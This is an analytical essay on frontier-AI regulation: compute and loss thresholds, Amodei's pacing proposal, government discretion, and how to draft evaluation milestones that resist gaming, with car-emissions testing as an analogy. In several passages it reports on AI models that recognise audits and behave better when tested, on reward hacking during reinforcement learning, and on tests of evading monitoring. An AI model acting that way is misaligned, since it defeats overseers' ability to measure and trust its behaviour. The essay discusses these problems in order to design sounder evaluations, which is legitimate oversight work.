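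As algorithms improved, the same computing threshold came to cover fewer of the most capable models. This had the same effect as narrowing the laws, although nobody weakened their text and supporters still describe them as covering frontier AI. The change drew little notice for a while because Anthropic knew how much computation it had used, while outside estimates were typically too high. In June, Anthropic (2026) gave lawmakers a hint by recommending a threshold of 10²⁵, citing its "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models." Lawmakers did not have the best evidence for that number until six months later.

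The gap will probably widen. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier with training runs below 10²⁶ operations even if it didn't limit the pace of its research, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay. Computing power still matters, but much of it goes into experiments, generated data and serving customers. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ training operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed and a rental price of $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, or 1.4 percent of the quarter's spending.

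Lowering the number would also cover some companies whose models are years behind the best, because more companies can afford 10²⁵ operations as chips get cheaper. These companies would have to pay for safety tests that were unlikely to find anything. Anthropic's proposal therefore covers only developers that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. This spares small companies, but it would also exempt a new laboratory that spent $900 million and sold nothing, even if it had the world's strongest model. Anthropic suggests that an agency review the criteria at least once a year, and that a test of capabilities may eventually have to supplement the number. California's Department of Technology must give the legislature its first recommendations on the definitions by January 1, 2027, four weeks after Kaplan's essay.

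### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure that does respond to better algorithms. Perplexity is the effective number of equally likely next words, and IBM once used it to measure how hard a speech task was. When models are compared on the same text, a lower perplexity means that the model predicts the text better. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

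Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a stated milestone. Loss is useful for this because it sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and so before some of the risks appear.

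Kaplan likes loss as a research tool but has three objections to using it as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. He compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
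| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, a stronger model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss usually sets "a lower bound on model capabilities" but not an upper one. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds the same weakness in OpenAI's chart, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss despite being released almost three years apart.

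The second objection is that a developer could easily make its model's loss look worse. It could change how training slows down at the end, add a second training objective, or format the test text differently from the training text. These changes need not weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. By contrast, a developer that wanted a worse capability score would have to sell a worse model or lie about its results. Anyone enforcing a loss limit would have to check whether the developer had made the model seem weaker than it is.

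The measurements also aren't comparable yet. Anthropic reports a loss of 0.237 for Fable 5.2, and OpenAI reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but each company used its own text and units. Mowshowitz adds that the result depends on how a developer splits words into tokens, and that OpenAI's test text is small. A neutral body could score every developer on the same unseen text, as DARPA arranged for speech recordings in the 1980s, and measure loss per character so that the choice of tokens doesn't affect the result. This would make the losses comparable but wouldn't resolve Kaplan's first objection.

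Kaplan also worries that developers who could not improve pretraining under a limit would put more reinforcement learning into smaller models, and might move ordinary text prediction into that stage to keep it outside the limit. Kaplan considers reinforcement learning more dangerous, because a mistake in how one task awards points can teach a model to pursue the score by any means.

Kaplan's evidence is suggestive at best. On an automated audit of misbehavior, where lower scores are better, Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent models, scored 3.19, and Fable 5.2, the largest, scored 2.67. But according to 凤凰网, he cautioned that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognized the audit. Kaplan also concedes that stronger pretraining carries its own danger, because models with lower loss can do more without writing out their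 reasoning.

Kaplan's objections are strong against a limit that uses loss alone, but Pachocki proposed a less crude rule. If loss gives a lower bound, a very low loss is still good evidence that a model is capable, and that evidence is available early. Kaplan would keep loss as a warning and add three measurements: a capability score after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Each of these is harder to agree on than loss, and Anthropic and its reviewers are already arguing over a factor of two in the third.

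### Amodei's outline and the waiting period

In his November essay, Amodei sketched a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes the law's five parts. Companies would assess a model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. Government or licensed testers would examine the model, and embedded evaluators would work inside the company. The government could block models that reached certain capabilities without matching gains in safety. Finally, a company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

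The attention to internal use matters because a trigger that depended on release would miss the model most able to speed up Anthropic's research. The company's strongest model in November scored 186.3 on its capability index, while Fable 5.2, its strongest released model, scored 179.4.

Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, for a model with "significantly greater capabilities." A developer could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Suppose regulators defined "significantly greater" as a gain of five points on Anthropic's index over the previous model in the same line. Fable 5 scored 169.9, Fable 5.1 scored 174.6 and Fable 5.2 scored 179.4. Neither step reaches five points, so neither would trigger a wait, although the line gained 9.5 points in all. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed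 a wait.

The word "used" is also a problem. A company might obey the rule by keeping its new model out of research, having it write training text for a smaller model, and giving researchers the smaller one. The starting date is also unclear if a company trains a model almost continuously. A rule could set the date at the first internal use of any version, but developers would then argue about what counts as a version.

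Anthropic is already trying a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models," as quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Safety and security work is exempt, which is sensible, but the company judges what its own research is aimed at, and a better method for finding a model's mistakes can improve both safety and capabilities. Häggström wants development to stop and considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei said the period could grow.

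Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the 60-to-90-day rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if it began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement. The 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks. Both figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty and assume far broader coverage than Amodei's wording would give. In the same model, Anthropic's decision to postpone its next pretraining run by at least six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues.

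Developers update their models often, so if a 90-day wait covered every improvement, their engineers would always work with tools three months old. Amodei notes that Anthropic has for years used AI for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, and a broad rule would delay those jobs too. If the definition also covered safety research, the rule would slow research it was meant to allow time for.

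Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. A badly drafted federal trigger would do much more damage if it also overrode the state laws that covered what it missed.

### Government discretion

Officials can also act without any published trigger. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then let them return on July 1. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although President Trump's June executive order called for a voluntary framework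 and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

Discretion has an advantage over a numerical threshold because a developer can't put a model out of officials' reach by training it with less computing power, and officials can respond to dangers that legislators didn't foresee. The department could have acted against a model that used 10²⁴ operations, for example.

The same freedom lets officials narrow the rule themselves. They can overlook a favored company's model, or decide that a test went well enough because they lack the staff to run a better one. Outsiders would have trouble noticing. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. If officials use the power too widely, customers lose a product they depend on, as Anthropic's did for 19 days, and a company may change its behavior on unrelated matters to stay in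 favor.

Amodei would let the government block models only through "a well-defined administrative process." Anthropic's June framework offers several ways to build one. An agency might have to go to court before imposing a penalty, treat equally capable models alike, and give developers a fast appeal. Under another option, the agency could act only on listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that restriction, which could weaken the whole arrangement. The main listed violation is a finding of significant catastrophic risk, which would come from the developer or an evaluator it had engaged. Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping" and suggests assigning highly rated evaluators at random. Random assignment would make the restriction much safer.

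Lifland doubts that any process can remove contested judgments, given how little anyone knows about measuring these risks, but would still rather have the government than the companies make those judgments.

A deadline can also allow a model to be released before anyone has judged it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal under which a federal testing center, CAISI, must evaluate every frontier model before release. The center could not block a model, and a developer could release one if the center ran out of time. Developers could therefore release untested models whenever the center had too few staff to finish, and Congress could cause this by cutting the center's budget, without amending the law.

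## Drafting and judging a milestone that resists narrowing

If a federal testing center runs out of time, the unfinished evaluation should not count as permission to release the model. Drafters can prevent this by deciding how to treat an unfinished test before testing begins. They need to decide several other matters then too, and most of the programs since 1954 left at least one of them undecided.

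### The clauses, in order

Suppose a state agency wants a program that answers telephone questions about disability benefits without staff, and will pay for three more years of work if an early version does well. The person drafting the agency's milestone could work through nine clauses.

1. Write the original aim next to the test. The agency wants to answer any question about disability benefits, but the test covers only payment dates. The drafter can enlarge the test or shrink the claim. The clause has failed if a press release gives the score and leaves out the words "payment dates."

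2. List each test condition beside the condition in real use. Test callers sit in a quiet office, while real ones may be at a bus stop. The drafter decides which differences to accept for now and sets a date for removing each one. An unlisted condition in the test report is a warning sign, like the masking tape that Carnegie Mellon's researchers put along a path for their robot.

3. Give the difficulty as a number, such as the perplexity of the callers' requests or the time a trained clerk needs to answer them. The measure is a poor one if two teams can report the same number for tasks that no clerk would call equally hard.

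4. List all human help and supplied knowledge. The drafter can forbid an item, allow it, or allow it only if the builders also report a score without it. To find help that nobody listed, the tester can run the system in an office where the builders have prepared nothing.

5. Hide the test cases and give them to an independent tester. The builders need other cases to practice on. If the score drops sharply on the hidden cases, the builders have probably fitted the system to the ones they had seen.

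6. Set a reliability score and the number of trials needed to support it. A score without a number of trials lets the builders stop testing after a lucky run.

7. Log every amendment with its date, its reason and the name of whoever asked for it. Changes that someone made after seeing early results deserve the closest reading.

8. Name the judge, and write down what will follow a pass, a fail and an unclear result. If the drafter leaves out the unclear result, whoever controls the money or the release will decide what it means.

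9. Set a date for a retest, and an earlier one if the builders change the system. Otherwise, people may go on quoting the score for a program that no longer exists.

Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union now give similar advice on measurement through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In *Best Practice* (2026), the network advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they choose a test. They should then divide the test items into three sets that don't overlap, using two to five items to explore how the model behaves, 70 to 80 percent to adjust prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent only for the final score. The network calls tuning on the final items "one of the most common and consequential mistakes." It also advises evaluators to record what they changed, why, and how the change affected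 the results.

The network also recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write and approve their experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start working with the model. A drafter could require this in the clause on amendments, so that later readers can compare the original plan with what the evaluators did.

The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it doesn't help with naming a judge or setting consequences. It also covers only existing automated tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced a draft that the network built on, says such tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives."

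NIST now offers to be the independent tester. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), developers can volunteer their models for tests on unseen data, and NIST will publish measures of uncertainty with the scores. The program began in July 2026 with three tests and results from one model. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports NIST's warning not to assume that these early scores predict performance in all real uses.

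### How many trials are enough

A ten-call demonstration is a poor way to tell whether the benefits program handles 95 percent of calls correctly or only 80 percent. At 95 percent, its chance of getting through all ten calls is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. At 80 percent, it would still get through all ten about one time in nine.

To support a claim about rare failures, a tester needs many more trials. If p is the true failure rate and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the agency wants 95 percent confidence that the program fails on fewer than 1 percent of calls. The test must then be long enough that a program with a failure rate of exactly 1 percent would get through it only 5 percent of the time:

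0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 299

Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives the approximate number of trials, which is 300 here and 3,000 for a failure rate of one in a thousand.

A rule that allows no failures needs the fewest trials, but it rejects many good systems. The three tests below are equally strict, since a program that fails on 1 percent of calls has about a 5 percent chance of passing any of them. They differ in how likely a program that fails on only 0.1 percent of calls is to pass.

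| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a program with a 0.1 percent failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

An agency that can run 473 calls should probably allow one failure. It must choose the number of calls and allowed failures before testing starts. If builders plan on 299 calls and ask to continue to 473 after a failure on call 250, they are seeking an extra chance to pass.

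Repeating the whole test causes a similar problem. A program with a 1 percent failure rate has a 5 percent chance of passing one official run, but a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). The amendment log should therefore list every official run, including failed ones.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the tester has only 30 questions and asks each one ten times. A program that gets a question right once will probably get it right again, so these 300 calls provide less information than 300 different questions would. A standard rough correction is to divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of repeats and r is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 calls count as about 300 / 5.5 ≈ 55 independent calls. A perfect score on 55 independent calls rules out only failure rates above about 5 percent.

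In a February 2026 statistical report, NIST distinguished a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent, and estimated the uncertainty with data from 22 models. A drafter who wants to know how a system will handle new callers needs to measure accuracy on the wider range, which requires more questions as well as more repeats.

### The 1971 speech specification, rewritten

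Reddy praised the 1971 study group for proposing specific performance goals instead of vague objectives, and much of its speech specification could stay as it was. The version below keeps the vocabulary, the room and the limit on errors, fills in the numbers the group left open, and adds the missing clauses.

| 1971 clause | Rewritten clause |
|---|---|
| No statement of the original aim | DARPA wants a machine that handles 10,000 words from any speaker by telephone. This milestone covers 1,000 words in a quiet room. Every announcement must include both sentences. |
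| 1,000 words, "slightly selected" | The tester selects 1,000 words from recordings of 50 people making requests to a human clerk. |
| "Highly artificial syntax" | The grammar has a perplexity of at least 20 per word, which the tester calculates using word frequencies from the recordings. The contractor reports what share of the recorded requests the grammar accepts. |
| "Many" cooperative speakers | The tester recruits 20 speakers whom the builders have never recorded. |
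| "Slight" tuning to each speaker | The builders may record ten sentences from each speaker. They also report a score without tuning. |
| Good microphone in a quiet room | The scored test uses these conditions. The tester repeats 100 requests by telephone and publishes that result separately. |
| Less than 10 percent semantic error | The speakers make 500 hidden requests. The machine passes with 38 errors or fewer and fails with 62 or more. Any number in between is unclear. |
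| A few times real time | The machine meets the 1971 limit on instructions. The contractor also reports how long the speakers waited. |
| Ready in 1976 | The test takes place in September 1976. The tester repeats it with new requests in 1978. |
| No judge or consequence | The National Bureau of Standards scores the test. After a pass, DARPA funds the second five years. After a fail, it ends the program or sets a new target. After an unclear result, the tester runs one more set of 500 requests. |

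The limit of 38 errors allows for luck. A machine with a true error rate of 10 percent would make about 50 errors in 500 requests, but would make 38 or fewer about 4 percent of the time. On a test of only 100 requests, it would make five errors or fewer about 6 percent of the time. An observed error rate of 5 percent on so short a test would therefore not quite establish, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate was below 10 percent. (These figures treat the requests as independent. Because each speaker makes 25 of them, a careful tester would add more speakers.)

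IBM's researchers did not publish perplexity until 1977, but the study group could have used Shannon's entropy, which dates from 1948. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to an entropy of about 4.3 bits per word.

Harpy could not have entered this test with the grammar it used in 1976, which had a perplexity of only 6.41. Quite possibly, no machine of the time would have passed it. The study group gave even its own, easier test only a "moderate chance of success," so the contractors might have refused the harder one. DARPA could then have lowered the required perplexity to 6 and put that number in the announcement. That test would have been as easy as the real one, but a manager deciding on the second five years could have seen how much of the original aim was left.

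### Reversing the clauses for a dangerous ability

The nine clauses guard against an undeserved pass by demanding strong proof that a threshold has been reached. The same demand helps a developer that would rather not reach the threshold. Four changes correct for this.

The threshold should have several conditions, and meeting any one of them should count as crossing it. A developer then can't avoid a verdict by disputing a single test. But false alarms become more likely. If three independent tests each have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 14 percent.

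A safety margin puts the trigger below the dangerous level. Its size depends on how fast the ability is growing and how long the developer needs to respond. Suppose AI progress becomes dangerous at 2 times its earlier rate, and the measured multiple is rising by 0.1 a month. If tests are three months apart and safeguards take two months to install, the multiple could rise by 0.5 before the safeguards are working. The trigger should therefore be no higher than 1.5 times the earlier rate, and lower if the measurement is uncertain.

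The rule also needs a minimum elicitation effort. The UK government's AI Security Institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and finds that current methods often transfer poorly to other models or tasks. A list of techniques would soon be out of date, so the drafter should also specify working days, tools and attempts. Twenty attempts without a success are compatible with a success rate of up to 14 percent per attempt, which is enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

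The last change is to presume that the model has crossed the threshold unless the evidence shows that it hasn't. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' frameworks, quotes one with a weaker rule, under which the company will run deeper tests if preliminary tests "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities." That is sensible, but the framework also needs a rule for when the deeper tests are unclear. The reviewers gave the company 50 percent for elicitation, partly because it had not tied its methods to the effort that attackers might make.

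An invented threshold shows how these changes fit together. A company writes, "If our periodic evaluations show that a model can substantially replace our AI researchers, we will apply enhanced safeguards." The company could later dispute almost every phrase in that sentence, even though it sounds firm.

| Original phrase | Rewritten clause |
|---|---|
| "our periodic evaluations" | An outside evaluator tests each new model before staff use it for research, and again every three months. |
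| "show" | The company treats the threshold as crossed unless the evaluator can rule out every condition below with 95 percent confidence. Late, incomplete or saturated tests rule out nothing. |
| "a model can" | The evaluator receives a version that does not refuse, with the tools that staff use. The evaluator spends at least 20 working days improving its performance and allows ten attempts at each project. |
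| "substantially replace our AI researchers" | Any one of these is enough: the model can complete at least half of all research projects of a stated kind that take a skilled person a week; researchers with the model complete three times as many projects as researchers without it; or AI progress reaches 1.5 times a stated earlier rate. |
| "we will apply" | The evaluator publishes the verdict and the reasons. The company may appeal, but the safeguards stay in place while it does. |
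| "enhanced safeguards" | Within seven days, the company cuts the model's access to training systems to a published list of uses and starts recording everything it does there. |
| No rule on amendments | If the company changes this text while a model is in testing, the evaluator publishes a verdict under each wording. |

The second row matters most when the result is close. Suppose the evaluator samples 60 hidden projects and the model completes 30 of them. To show with 95 percent confidence that the model could complete at least half of all such projects, the evaluator would need at least 37 successes. To show with the same confidence that it could not, the evaluator would need 23 or fewer. Any result from 24 to 36, including this one, therefore counts as "not crossed" if the evaluator must prove that the model met the milestone, and as "crossed" if the evaluator must prove that it didn't.

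The presumption also gives the company a reason to pay for better tests, because vague results now count against it. However, the company may have to restrict a harmless model. That is reasonable when the safeguards are recording and limited access, as here, but it would be harder to defend if the company had to delete the model, because a fair rule should require more evidence for harsher consequences.

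Researchers might also be unable to run these tests well. Sixty one-week projects would take one person more than a year, and a comparison of people with and without the model needs enough people to detect a difference. With *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST opened draft guidance on such tests for public comment on November 24, so drafters don't yet have a final version to follow.

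### Road tests for cars

European car rules offer a way to check the advice to test under real conditions. Regulators relied on laboratory tests for both nitrogen oxides (NOx) and carbon dioxide (CO2). In 2017 they added a road test that manufacturers had to pass for NOx, but continued to certify CO2 in the laboratory.

Over successive standards, the European Union cut its NOx limit for diesel cars from 500 to 80 milligrams per kilometer. Manufacturers met the limits on a fixed laboratory test cycle, but roadside measurements of passing cars showed almost no fall in diesel NOx from the Euro 2 standard to Euro 5, three standards later, according to *Determination of Real-World Emissions from Passenger Vehicles Using Remote Sensing Data* (2018) by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization.

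ICCT's *Road tested* combined on-road results for 541 diesel cars. Those approved under Euro 5 emitted 4.1 times their limit on average, or about 740 milligrams per kilometer. Those approved under the stricter Euro 6 emitted 4.5 times theirs, or about 360 milligrams per kilometer. The Euro 6 cars were cleaner, but only 10 percent of them would have met their limit on the road.

Officials knew about the gap before the public did. *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, reports that the Commission had been working on road tests since 2007 and that the center's own tests had shown the problem since 2012. In October 2014, ICCT's *Real-World Exhaust Emissions from Modern Diesel Cars* (2014) called for rules that would control emissions in most real driving, not only in the test cycle. Most drivers heard about the gap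 in September 2015, when news broke that Volkswagen had installed software that recognized the test and cut emissions during it. TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025) finds that all manufacturers were implicated.

From September 2017, new models had to pass on the road as well. The Joint Research Centre has since tested about 90 cars approved under this rule, and all met the road limits. Most of the earlier diesels it tested had exceeded their limits, in some conditions by several grams per kilometer.

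Part of this success came from a generous allowance. Diesel cars could at first emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams per kilometer, because portable instruments were less precise. Deutsche Umwelthilfe, a German campaign group, pointed to a Ford Focus that passed at 119 milligrams. That car would have failed after regulators cut the allowance to 1.43 times the limit, or 114 milligrams, and they later cut it again to 1.1 times. The allowance gave manufacturers the benefit of any measurement error, whereas the margin in a test for a dangerous AI ability should favor the public.

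The result for CO2 was different. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that cars registered in 2001 emitted 4 percent more than their official values, and cars registered in 2016 about 37 percent more. A more realistic laboratory test then reduced the gap to about 8 percent in 2018, but it started to grow again. Fuel meters in about 8 million cars showed a gap of 18 percent for cars registered in 2021 and 19 percent for those registered in 2023. Drivers' own fuel records show a smaller gap of 11 to 12 percent for the same years, but it was also widening.

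The gap was much larger for plug-in hybrids, which run on a battery or on fuel. Those registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official value, mainly because the official calculation assumed that people would drive on the battery far more than they do. The table of test conditions should catch this kind of error, since a regulator could have compared the assumption with how owners drive.

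The contrast between the two gases is evidence for road testing, but road testing was not the only difference between them. Governments also strengthened their checks on cars already in use, and the scandal gave manufacturers another reason to reduce NOx. Manufacturers already had equipment that could reduce NOx, while cutting CO2 from an engine means burning less fuel. Still, the same companies built cars for both rules over the same years. Among cars with engines, official CO2 emissions fell by 16 percent from 2018 to 2023, while estimated real emissions fell by 1 percent.

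European law now requires the Commission to consider lowering a manufacturer's CO2 target in later years to make up for excess emissions if the gap between test and road results keeps growing. An agency buying AI systems could similarly count failures during the first six months of use. If the benefits program failed on 1 percent of calls in the test but 4 percent in service, the agency would suspend its pass until it met the standard on real calls.

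Like Volkswagen's software, an AI model may behave differently when the wording of a task suggests that it is a test. The International Network advises evaluators to report any signs of this, but warns that a model may detect a test without any mention of it in its output. Records from real use are therefore a valuable check on a safety score, even when the tester kept every question hidden.

### Loopholes, discretion and old tests

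Detailed rules can lead people to satisfy the wording and ignore the purpose. A commentator in Corporate Compliance Insights warns that organizations can get good at proving they finished an assessment, even if it covered the wrong risk. Automated scoring adds to the problem, because evaluators may test what a computer can grade instead of what they need to know.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft released in August, starts with an organization's objectives before turning to measurements. This order helps with drafting, but a contractor can still find a loophole in a good specification. DARPA's 2003 race rules addressed this by letting the chief judge exclude a vehicle that met every numbered rule without showing real autonomy.

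Giving a judge that power invites the opposite complaint, that broad rules let officials favor whomever they like. One solution is to let the judge be stricter than the written rules but never more lenient. The judge of the benefits program may fail a system that meets every clause but defeats the stated aim, and may never pass one that misses a clause. For a dangerous ability, the judge may declare a threshold crossed on evidence the drafter didn't foresee, but may not excuse a model that meets a listed condition.

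A judge could still use this power unfairly against a company. The rule should therefore require the judge to give written reasons, and allow the company an appeal and a retest limited to the defect the judge identified. The judge would still have discretion, but the company would know what it had to fix, and the public could compare the judge's reasons across cases.

The objection about age is harder to answer because AI models improve quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that in 2025 models began completing expert-level cybersecurity tasks, which typically require at least ten years of experience. A test that only experts could pass in 2024 may soon be too easy to show differences between models. Official guidance also takes time to produce. NIST is accepting comments on its November draft for 90 days, while Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 69 days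 after it published the system card for Mythos 5.1.

The drafter should therefore fix the aim, the difficulty and the scoring rule, but let the tester replace the questions. The drafter can also require that a test be retired automatically, for example when any model scores above 90 percent, after which nobody could use it as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The tester should retest sooner than planned when new tools or a better elicitation method appear, since either can make an old result obsolete even if the model hasn't changed.

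Replacing all the questions at once would make it hard to tell whether a higher score came from a better model or an easier test. With 60 hidden research projects, the evaluator could replace 20 every three months and score each new model on the 40 that remain as well as on the full set. Preparing 20 projects, each a week long, would take about 20 weeks of skilled work each quarter, or one or two people working full time.
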